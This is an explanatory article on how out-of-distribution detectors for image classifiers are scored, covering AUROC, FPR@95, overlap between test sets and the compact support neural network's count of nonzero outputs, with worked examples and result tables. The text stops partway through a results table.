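# Scoring out-of-distribution detection on image benchmarks: AUROC, counts of nonzero outputs, and the choice of test sets

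## How an out-of-distribution detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from somewhere other than the model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Images from the same source and classes as the training data count as in-distribution (ID), and all other images count as OOD. A detector gives each image a number that whoever runs the classifier can use to decide whether to keep the classifier's answer or pass the image to a person.

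Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on handwritten digits and then shows it a picture of a shirt. The classifier has ten outputs, one per digit, and none for "not a digit", so it returns a digit. An even spread of probability, 10% to each digit, would reveal the problem, but the classifier usually favors one digit, mostly because of how it calculates probabilities. The last step in most classifiers is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class's raw score (the logit) and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. This turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. If one logit is 3 higher than nine equal ones, its class gets a probability of 69%; if it is 5 higher, the probability is 94%. A shirt whose outline happens to match a few strokes of an 8 may produce a lead that large.

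Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and found that the probability of its top class averaged 91%. Researchers usually call this probability the classifier's confidence. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, report that confidence computed from a network's own output generally tends to be too high.

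### The protocol and its origin

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded from their noise experiment that the top softmax probability is a bad estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, but still tends to be lower on foreign images than on familiar ones. If so, it can serve as a detection score even though it should not be read as a probability. Researchers call this maximum-softmax score a post-hoc detector because it comes from a classifier that already exists. The paper, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2017, also proposed a set of standard tests, which run as follows for images.

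1. Train a classifier on one dataset.
2. Run that dataset's held-out test images through the classifier and record a detection score for each. These are the ID scores.
3. Run images from a different dataset through the same classifier and record their scores in the same way. These are the OOD scores.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their out-of-distribution data for MNIST were Omniglot (handwritten characters), notMNIST (characters from printed typefaces), CIFAR-10 images turned black and white, and two kinds of random noise. For both CIFAR datasets, they used noise and photographs from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene. They resized images where the formats did not match.

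Most experiments in this field still have this shape, and a handful of datasets recur in them.

- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square.
- EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters in the same format.
- Fashion-MNIST copies the format again, with ten kinds of clothing, shirts among them, in place of digits.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
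- CIFAR-100 has the same image size and the same counts, but divides them among 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) shows digits again, this time cropped from colour photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and a validation set of 50,000 that researchers generally use for testing.

A detector's score depends heavily on which out-of-distribution dataset it is tested on. Researchers grade these datasets as near or far according to how closely their content resembles the training classes.

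Many detectors invented since 2016 have adjustable settings, and the four steps don't cover how to choose them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a shared benchmark for OOD detection, lists several earlier papers that chose settings using the test images, including the OOD ones. Tuning a detector on the images it will be tested on makes its score too high, so the benchmark keeps separate images for tuning. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these are 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 images from twenty categories of another dataset, Tiny ImageNet. None of those twenty categories appears among the OOD test images.

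A similar leak can occur when researchers train a detector on examples of OOD images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their benchmark allowed the OOD training and test images to share categories. The detector can then learn the supposedly unknown categories during training, which makes the task ordinary classification.

### From scores to a curve

A detector here gives each image a single score, and a higher score means the image is more likely to be in-distribution (ID). *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention, treating images with low scores as untrustworthy. The user picks a threshold, accepts every image that scores at or above it, and rejects the rest.

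At any threshold, the detector accepts some share of the ID images, which should be high, and some share of the OOD images, which should be low. Lowering the threshold can raise both shares but never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the ID share against the OOD share as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest.

To draw an example ROC curve, suppose four ID images score 9, 7, 4 and 0, and three OOD images score 5, 2 and 0.

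| Threshold | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The AUROC is the area under this curve, which splits into three strips of width 1/3. The first strip has height 1/2 and the second 3/4. The third slopes from 3/4 up to 1 because one ID image and one OOD image share the score 0 and pass the threshold together. The areas are 1/6, 1/4 and 7/24, which add up to 17/24, or 0.708.

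An easier way to get the same number is to pair every ID image with every OOD image and count the pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The ID images at 9 and 7 each score above all three OOD images, and the one at 4 scores above two. The ID image at 0 scores below the OOD images at 5 and 2 and ties with the one at 0, which counts as one half. The total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 out of 12 pairs, or 0.708. The AUROC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting one half. A score that carries no information gets an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1.

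The interpretation of AUROC as the share of correctly ranked pairs predates neural network benchmarks. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists using 109 brain scans that one reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs with one patient from each group. The diseased patient's scan had the higher rating in 2,642 pairs, counting each tie as half, so the area was 0.893.

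They also gave a formula for the sampling error, which came to 3.2 percentage points for those 109 scans. With 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 OOD images and an AUROC near 0.9, the same formula gives less than half a percentage point. It accounts only for variation in which images are drawn from the two datasets. Retraining the classifier or choosing a different OOD dataset can change the AUROC by much more.

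Many papers also report the FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, which is a single point on the curve. It is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. In the example, accepting 95% of four images means accepting all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0, and there the detector accepts every OOD image too. One ID image with a very low score therefore raises the FPR@95 to 100%, although the AUROC of 0.708 looks moderately good. Real test sets have thousands of images, so the detector can reject the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, but the FPR@95 still depends on low-scoring ID images much more than the AUROC does.

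The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists both as common measures for images and defines them in this orientation. The AUROC gets more attention. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), it is the standard measure on OpenOOD's public leaderboard.

### Which side counts as positive

Papers differ in which group is called positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed their AUROC with ID images as the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, and orient their score so that a higher value means an image is more likely to be OOD.

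For the AUROC none of this matters as long as the score changes sign along with the labels. If an ID score S beats an OOD score E, then −E beats −S, so the count of wins stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel make this point themselves. (Someone who flips one and forgets the other gets 1 minus the right answer, 0.292 in place of 0.708.)

FPR@95 depends on which class is treated as positive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treats ID as positive and defines FPR@95 as the fraction of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. If OOD is positive instead, the threshold has to catch 95% of the OOD images, and the false positives are ID images rejected by mistake. In the seven-image example, catching all three OOD images means rejecting every image with a score of 5 or lower, including two of the four ID images. This gives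 an FPR@95 of 50%, compared with 100% under the usual definition.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions. It treats OOD images as positive but sets the threshold for FPR@95 where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the ID data, so its FPR@95 is the usual quantity despite the labels. A reader comparing FPR@95 figures from two papers needs to know where each set its threshold.

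### Only the order counts

If the top score in the example changed from 9 to 900, the AUROC would still be 0.708, because that image would still have the higher score in the same three pairs. The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, as Hanley and McNeil note, so any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The AUROC therefore does not measure calibration. A calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. A digit classifier that gave every digit 99% and every shirt 98% would be badly overconfident about shirts, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results come close to this. The table lists the average top probability on the OOD images beside the AUROC.

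| Training data | OOD images | Average top probability on OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 86% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 87% | 0.95 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
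| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 0.88 |

The digit classifier gave uniform noise an average score of 83%, which is too high to signal a problem on its own. The score still separated noise from digits almost perfectly, presumably because nearly all the digits scored even higher.

An AUROC depends on the classifier and on both datasets being compared. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 77%, but the AUROC was 0.97 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 20.7% of its own test images wrong, against about 5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. It was probably less confident about many of its test images, which likely explains the lower AUROC, because more of them would have scored below the noise.

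Average confidence doesn't determine how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident on scenes (72% on average) than on noise (77%), but the scenes were harder to separate from familiar images. That can happen if the scores for scenes vary widely and some of them overlap with the scores for familiar images.

The paper describes the ID group as the correctly classified test images in one place and as all test images in another. The difference can hardly affect the AUROC for MNIST, where the error rate is 1.69%, but it could for CIFAR-100, since misclassified images tend to have low scores and leaving them out would raise the AUROC.

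The AUROC also ignores the ratio of ID to OOD images. Copying each of the three OOD images in the example ten times gives 85 wins in 120 pairs, the same fraction as before. This makes it convenient for comparing test sets of different sizes, but a user who expects one OOD image in a thousand will also want to know how the detector performs at a particular threshold. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the ratio. Precision is the share of true positives among everything the detector labels positive. A score with no information has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives in the test set. With ID images as positives, this baseline is 33% for CIFAR-10 against SUN scenes and 49% for CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise. An AUPR therefore needs its baseline printed next to it, as theirs had. Other papers avoid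 the problem by fixing the ratio; *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021), for example, uses equal numbers of ID and OOD images.

### The ceiling that overlap imposes

This scoring assumes that the OOD images really are OOD. The label normally comes from the dataset, not from inspecting each image, and datasets overlap. For example, when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set, a scene dataset used as OOD may contain a street with a truck, which is a CIFAR-10 class. A detector that accepts this image as in-distribution is correct, but its score falls.

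A short calculation gives the size of the penalty, where c is the share of the OOD set that overlaps with the training classes. It assumes that the scores of these overlapping images follow the same distribution as those of the ID test set, and that the detector scores every genuine OOD image below every ID image. The first step is to draw one image from each set.

- With probability 1 − c the OOD image is genuine, and the ID image wins for certain.
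- With probability c the OOD image is an overlapping one. The two scores then come from the same distribution, so neither side has an advantage, and the ID image wins half the time, counting ties as one half.

The AUROC is therefore (1 − c) × 1 + c × 1/2 = 1 − c/2. An overlap of 2% caps it at 0.99, 10% at 0.95 and 20% at 0.90. These caps are approximate, because a finite batch of overlapping images will score slightly above or below the ID average by chance.

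Overlaps of this size occur. When building their CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, another collection of scenes, because they overlapped with CIFAR. In a test set of 10,000 images, 1,203 overlapping ones would make c about 0.12 and the ceiling about 0.94. Overlap also raises the FPR@95. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 95% of the overlapping ones, so even the perfect detector could not get below 0.95 × c, or 11%.

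The same reasoning can be used to recover an imperfect detector's AUROC on the genuine OOD images alone. If that AUROC is A, the detector's AUROC on the contaminated test set is (1 − c) × A + c/2. For example, a reported AUROC of 0.90 with 10% overlap corresponds to 0.944 on the genuine OOD images. Under the assumption, the overlap multiplies the differences between detectors by 1 − c but doesn't change their ranking.

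The AUROC limit of 1 − c/2 assumes that overlapping images score like ID images, which may not be true. A truck from another dataset may differ from a CIFAR truck in sharpness, framing or resizing method, and a detector that responds to these differences may score it lower than the CIFAR trucks. That detector can exceed 1 − c/2. On a contaminated test set, it can even outrank a detector that accepts trucks from any source, although the second detector is better for most purposes.

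## The compact support network and its count of nonzero outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the top probability from an unmodified classifier. In *The Compact Support Neural Network*, Barbu and Mou (2021) changed the classifier, aiming to make it output zero for every class when an image is far from the training data. Counting the OOD images that get a nonzero output for any class then gives a measure of OOD detection in addition to the AUROC.

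### A neuron with a bounded response

A standard neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sum is positive on one side of a boundary and grows with distance from it, so an input that looks nothing like the training data can still produce a very large output. Barbu and Mou suspect that this is the root cause of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

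Their replacement computes

f(x) = max(0, α(R − |x|² − |w|² − b) + 2w·x + b).

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. The term w·x is the sum of each input times its weight, and |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. R controls the size of the region where the neuron responds, and the shape parameter α runs from 0 to 1.

Setting α to 0 leaves max(0, 2w·x + b), which is an ordinary ReLU neuron. Setting it to 1 cancels the bias, and the rest simplifies to max(0, R − |x − w|²), which is positive only when x lies within a distance √R of w. For values in between, completing the square turns the expression inside the maximum into

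α(R_α² − |x − w/α|²), where R_α² = R + b(1/α − 1) + |w|²(1/α² − 1).

The neuron's output is therefore nonzero only inside a ball with centre w/α and radius R_α. A function's support is the region where it is nonzero, and "compact" means roughly that this region is bounded. The US patent application *Compact Support Neural Network* (Barbu and Mou, 2022) describes the same neuron but uses R² in place of R.

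With a single input, the ball is an interval. The table uses w = 2, R = 1 and b = 0, and its last column gives the neuron's output for an input of 4.

| α | Centre | Radius | Responds between | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 0.70 and 4.30 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.61 | 0.39 and 7.61 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.92 | 0.08 and 39.92 | 14.1 |
| 0 | none | none | 0 and infinity | 16 |

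At α = 0.8, for example, the squared radius is 1 + 4 × (1/0.64 − 1) = 3.25, so the radius is about 1.80. As α falls, the left end of the interval approaches 0 and the right end grows towards infinity. At α = 0, the interval becomes the half-line of an ordinary neuron. Any α above 0 gives a bounded region, but it can be very large. At α = 0.1, this neuron responds most strongly to an input of 20, which is ten times its weight.

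A compact support neural network (CSNN) has a layer of these neurons just before the output layer. The output layer computes one number per class as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with no bias. If an input falls outside every ball, all the neurons output zero, and so does every class. With ten classes, the softmax then gives each a probability of exactly 10%, whereas an ordinary digit classifier given an image of a shirt does not spread its probability evenly. If the output layer had a bias, the class with the largest bias would get the highest probability whenever all the neurons output zero.

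### Raising α during training

Training such a network directly at α = 1 is hard because a neuron with a small ball outputs zero for nearly every image. Those images give the neuron no gradient, and so no information about which way to adjust its weights. Barbu and Mou avoid this by starting from an ordinary network and shrinking the balls gradually.

1. Train an ordinary convolutional classifier, whose early layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features.
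2. Freeze those early layers, run the training images through them and record the features.
3. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of features. A typical image then has |x| close to 1, so a given R has a similar meaning whatever the size of d.
4. Train the last two layers on the rescaled features, raising α a little after each pass through the training images (an epoch). Training also adjusts R for each neuron.

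Training took 510 epochs in the image experiments, the first ten at α = 0. A second version, CSNN-F, reattaches the trained layers to the convolutional layers and trains the whole network for six more epochs. α stays fixed for the first two and rises by 0.005 in each of the last four.

In practice, Barbu and Mou stop before α reaches 1, because the training and test errors stay flat at first and then rise. The geometry suggests why they rise. Suppose an image's features and a neuron's weights both have length 1, and the bias is 0. The neuron then responds when w·x, the cosine of the angle between them, exceeds α(1 − R/2). With R at 0.01, the value that Barbu and Mou used, the angle has to be below 90° at α = 0, below about 46° at α = 0.7 and below about 6° at α = 1. In a space of several hundred features, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so at α = 1 the neuron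 would respond to little besides near-copies of its own weights. Trained neurons will have other lengths and other values of R, but the trend should be similar. Barbu and Mou also attribute the rise to the large distances between points in high-dimensional spaces. They prove that, for any α above 0, a network with enough of these neurons can approximate any continuous and integrable function as closely as desired, so the rising error does not come from a limit on what such networks can represent.

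According to Barbu and Mou's patent application, random initialization leaves some neurons that output zero for every training image. These dead neurons are never updated, and they sometimes produce small regions of high confidence far from the training data. The remedy is to prune (delete) them during training.

The later article claims that the network is guaranteed to output zero away from the training examples, but its training procedure has no pruning step. The neuron's formula guarantees only that each neuron outputs zero outside a bounded ball. Whether these balls lie near the training data depends on how training went and on whether anyone removed the dead neurons.

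### Counting the images with any output

Barbu posted the first version of the paper on 1 April 2021. It reports NZ (for "nonzero"), the percentage of OOD samples for which the network gives nonzero outputs. A lower NZ is better. NZ describes a set of images, because a single image either has a nonzero output or doesn't.

The patent application explains that, for samples from any distribution, the share with nonzero outputs (NZ) estimates how much of that distribution's probability falls inside the network's support. With 10,000 images and a true share of 60%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The patent application also calls the all-zero response a stricter measure of lack of confidence than those available for other networks, since an ordinary network hardly ever outputs exactly zero for every class.

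To compute an AUROC, Barbu and Mou score each image by its largest class output before any softmax, not by NZ. An image outside every ball scores 0, and any other image can have any score. An image with a top output of 0.001 counts the same toward NZ as one with a top output of 20, but the AUROC depends on how all of these images rank.

Barbu and Mou's journal article, published in *Sensors* in December 2021, no longer includes NZ. Its plots show the errors and the AUROC against α, while the earlier plots also showed NZ. The article doesn't explain the change, and the reviewers' comments published with it don't mention NZ. NZ still appears in Mou (2022), the doctoral dissertation *Sparse Dictionary Learning & the Compact Support Neural Network*, defended in April 2022.

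#### Two moons

The simplest experiment uses points in a plane instead of images. The ID points form two interlocking half-circles, one per class, scaled to fit in a square with sides of length 1. Barbu and Mou made the OOD points by laying a 100 by 100 grid of points over a square with sides of length 2 around the data and removing every grid point within 0.1 of an ID point, which left 8,763 points.

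The network had 128 compact support neurons and was trained on 200 points for 2,000 epochs. According to Mou, α rises quickly at first and then more slowly, passing 0.5 at around epoch 357 and reaching 1 at around epoch 1,668. Pruning left 73 of the 128 neurons. The training and test errors were quite large at α = 0 and close to zero at α = 1. At α = 1, the network's confidence was 50% (the minimum with two classes) almost everywhere except close to the training points. The responsive region was already fairly small at α = 0.6.

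Because the grid points are evenly spaced, NZ is the share of the surrounding area (about 3.5 square units) where the network's output is nonzero. It doesn't cover the plane beyond the grid, where a dead neuron's ball could also lie. It also excludes the strip within 0.1 of the data, so a ball can extend slightly past the half-circles without raising NZ.

The zeros work well in another small example from the dissertation. Mou trained a network on two species of iris and tested it on a third, setosa, whose measurements are far from those of the other two. Mou reports that the neurons trained on the first two species all output zero for setosa, and suggests using these zeros as a signal to add a neuron for a new class.

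#### CIFAR-10 at α = 0.7

Results on photographs were weaker. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, NZ was about 60% at α = 0.7, so about 40% of these images had all-zero outputs and a detection score of 0. Yet the AUROC rose only slightly, as Mou notes when repeating the result from the first version. These values come from a single training run.

The AUROC changed little because of how zeros are handled in its calculation. The NZ figure alone might suggest a large improvement, since an ordinary network would give nearly all of those images some nonzero output.

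### How zeros enter the AUROC

Let z_o be the share of OOD images with all-zero outputs, so NZ on the OOD set is 1 − z_o. Let z_i be the same share for ID images, and let A be the AUROC computed only from images with nonzero outputs. We assume for now that every image with a nonzero output has a positive score. A random pair of one ID image and one OOD image then falls into one of four cases. The last two columns use the illustrative values z_o = 0.4, z_i = 0.1 and A = 0.85, chosen to be close to the CIFAR-10 case.

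| ID image | OOD image | Share of pairs | ID image wins | Share in the example | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | Zero | z_o(1 − z_i) | Always | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Zero | Zero | z_o·z_i | Tie, counts one half | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Nonzero | Nonzero | (1 − z_o)(1 − z_i) | With probability A | 0.54 | 0.459 |
| Zero | Nonzero | (1 − z_o)z_i | Never | 0.06 | 0 |

Adding the contributions gives

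AUROC = z_o(1 − z_i) + z_o·z_i/2 + (1 − z_o)(1 − z_i)A,

or 0.839 in the example. This is lower than A, even though four times as large a share of the OOD images got zeros. The ID images at zero lose to every OOD image that has an output, and those losses outweigh the gains. If no ID image had an all-zero output, the same network would reach 0.91.

A detector could use only the zeros, accepting every image with a nonzero output and rejecting the rest. All the accepted images would tie, so A would be 1/2 and the formula would reduce to 1/2 + (z_o − z_i)/2, which is 0.65 in the example. With this rule nobody has to choose a threshold, but it accepts 60% of the OOD images along with 90% of the ID ones. Most of the network's ability to separate the two datasets comes from the size of the nonzero outputs, which NZ ignores.

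By the same reasoning, NZ can fall a lot with little effect on the AUROC. Suppose a detector has no tied scores, and we set its lowest scores to zero, choosing the cutoff so that 40% of the OOD images and 10% of the ID images score zero. Any pair with at least one image above the cutoff keeps its order. Only the pairs with both images below it change, and they make up 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of all pairs. Each of those becomes a tie, which counts as one half instead of 1 or 0, so the AUROC changes by at most 0.02. It falls if the detector was ranking those pairs better than chance.

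An output of zero for an OOD image helps the AUROC when that image would otherwise have outscored many ID images. Most of the CIFAR-100 images that the network reduced to zero had probably been near the bottom of the ranking before. We can't be certain, because raising α also changes the scores of all the other images.

The formula relies on nonzero images having positive scores, which the network does not guarantee. The hidden neurons never output a negative number, but the weights in the output layer can be negative, so an image that activates a few neurons might get a negative output for every class. Its detection score would then be below 0, and it would rank as further out of distribution than an image that activated no neurons. This is probably uncommon for ID images, since training rewards a high output for the correct class. Counting the images with negative scores would show how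 often it happens.

### Why the count for familiar images matters

A network that output zero for every input would be useless, but its NZ would be 0% on any OOD dataset, the best possible value. The AUROC would show the problem, because z_o and z_i would both equal 1, so every pair would be a tie and the result would be 0.5. NZ would show it only if the researcher also reported NZ for the ID test set, which a definition restricted to OOD samples leaves out.

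The share of ID images that score 0 affects the FPR@95 even more sharply. If 10% of ID images score 0, accepting every image with a positive score captures only 90% of the ID images, short of the required 95%. The next available threshold is 0, which accepts every OOD image too, so the FPR@95 is 1.0.

Some software instead interpolates linearly between neighbouring points on the ROC curve. In the example, the last segment starts where all the nonzero images have been accepted, at 60% of OOD images and 90% of ID images, and ends at 100% of both. Halfway along, at 95% of ID images, the FPR@95 is 0.8. A user could achieve this by accepting all the nonzero images and tossing a coin for each of the others, but few users would want to do so.

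The next table keeps z_o at 0.4 and A at 0.85 and varies only the share of ID images at zero.

| ID images at zero | AUROC | AUROC from the zeros alone | FPR@95, no interpolation | FPR@95, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.910 | 0.700 | 0.6 or less | 0.6 or less |
| 5% | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.6 or less | 0.6 or less |
| 10% | 0.839 | 0.650 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.768 | 0.600 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

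Without interpolation, the FPR@95 jumps from at most 0.6 to 1.0 when the ID share at zero passes 5%. A change of a few dozen images in a test set of 10,000 could cause that jump while barely changing the AUROC. An FPR@95 for a network with many tied scores therefore needs a note on how the software handled ties.

Mou doesn't give a measured value of z_i for CIFAR-10. The dissertation, like the first version of the paper, infers that at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images have a score of 0, because the test error is below 10%. The reasoning is that an image with all-zero outputs has no predicted class, so it must count as an error.

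Whether an all-zero output counts as an error depends on how the software breaks ties. When all ten outputs are equal, a common rule is to return the first class on the list, which for CIFAR-10 is airplane, so an airplane with all-zero outputs would count as correctly classified. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If the all-zero outputs were spread evenly over the classes, one in ten would count as correct, and a test error of 10% would allow z_i to reach 11.1%. Choosing at random among the tied classes gives about the same figure. In the worst case, all 1,000 airplanes have all-zero outputs and still count as correct, and z_i could be as high as 20%. The inference holds exactly only if the software counts every all-zero output as an error.

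Even then, 10% is only an upper limit on z_i, because most of the network's errors may be ordinary mistakes with nonzero outputs, such as a cat labelled as a dog. The true z_i could be 1% or 9%, and the table shows that the difference matters for both measures. Running the code that counted zeros for CIFAR-100 on the ID test set would have given the true value.

### Bounded in feature space only

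Barbu and Mou argue that α doesn't have to reach 1 for the network to be safe. Their image experiments use between 512 and 1,024 features, and in a space with that many dimensions the balls fill an extremely small part of the volume. They conclude that high confidence on OOD data is unlikely. That would be convincing if OOD images were scattered at random through feature space, but an NZ of about 60% on CIFAR-100 suggests that they aren't. Photographs of unfamiliar objects go through the same convolutional layers as the training images, and many of them end up in the same small region. (Some of that 60% may have very small outputs, so it isn't a measure of high confidence.)

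The convolutional layers also limit what the bounded region can guarantee. They consist of ordinary neurons and compress the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image into a much shorter list, so very different images can have nearly the same features. An image whose pixels are far from those of every training image can therefore still have features inside a ball. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that the network doesn't have compact support in the space of images and can still make confident mistakes. Their patent application includes a formula for a convolutional version of the neuron, and in the article they propose networks with several compact support layers as future work.

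## The published comparison: what its AUROC table supports

Barbu and Mou trained the CSNN and CSNN-F on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tested each classifier on three OOD datasets, and did the same for several earlier methods. They concluded that their networks usually beat the existing ones on both AUROC and test error (the share of ID test images misclassified). Their figures support this for CSNN-F on CIFAR-100. Other claimed advantages depend on a single OOD dataset, or on numbers copied from an experiment with a different setup.

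### The rival methods

The simplest competing method is an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN). Barbu and Mou also tested an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten CNNs trained from different random starting weights. Far from the training data, the ten networks tend to be confident on different inputs, so averaging lowers the confidence there. Training ten networks takes much more computation than training one, and Barbu and Mou left ensembles out when they named the best method.

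*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). DUQ keeps one centre per class in feature space and scores an image by exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest centre and σ, the length scale, sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A penalty during training discourages the network from becoming insensitive to changes in the image, because an insensitive network can give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

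*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP constrains the weights of each layer so that distances between features roughly follow meaningful distances between inputs. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

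### ACET and the theorem behind it

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) started from a theorem about ordinary networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input, multiplying it by a large enough number pushes a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as desired.

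A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As t grows, the input tx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the highest logit's lead over the others grows roughly in proportion to t, so the probability of its class approaches 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is very likely to hold in a trained network. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose neurons respond according to distance from a centre, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data.

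Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover real images. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on random noise. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they projected the multiplied images back into the valid pixel range, the classifier still assigned confidence above 95% to 99.9% of them.

ACET tries to remove this confidence through training.

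1. Fill half of each training batch with ordinary training images and the other half with smoothed noise.
2. For each noise image, search for a nearby image on which the network is as confident as possible. The search may change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Train the network to classify the ordinary images correctly and to spread its probability evenly on the images that the search found.

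With ACET, the median multiplier for CIFAR-10 rose to 45.3 and the share of confident projected images fell to 3.4%, so high confidence was harder to reach but still possible, as the theorem implies for any ReLU network.

Hein and colleagues used EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey CIFAR-10 images as OOD data for the MNIST classifier. They tested each CIFAR classifier on SVHN, classroom photographs from the LSUN scene collection, part of ImageNet, and the other CIFAR dataset. They also tested every classifier on noise and on adversarial images, which they made by searching for changes that raised the network's confidence.

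### The results

The next table condenses Barbu and Mou's results. It leaves out an RBF network, which had test errors of 18% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble of five. Every row except test error gives the AUROC. All figures except those for ACET are averages over ten runs.

| Trained on | Measure or OOD set | CNN | ACET | DUQ | SNGP | CSNN | CSNN-F | Ten CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
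| MNIST | Test error | 0.53% | 0.66% | 0.57% | 0.54% | 0.52% | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| | EMNIST | 0.983 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| | Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| | Average | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test error | 5.99% | 8.44% | 6.73% | 6.35% | 7.28% | 6.18% | 4.59% |
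| | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.885 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.897 |
| | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.914 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| | ImageNet | 0.834 | 0.859 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.854 | 0.869 |
| | Average | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.891 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | Test error | 26.18% | 32.24% | 31.60% | 26.30% | 30.89% | 24.46% | 21.86% |
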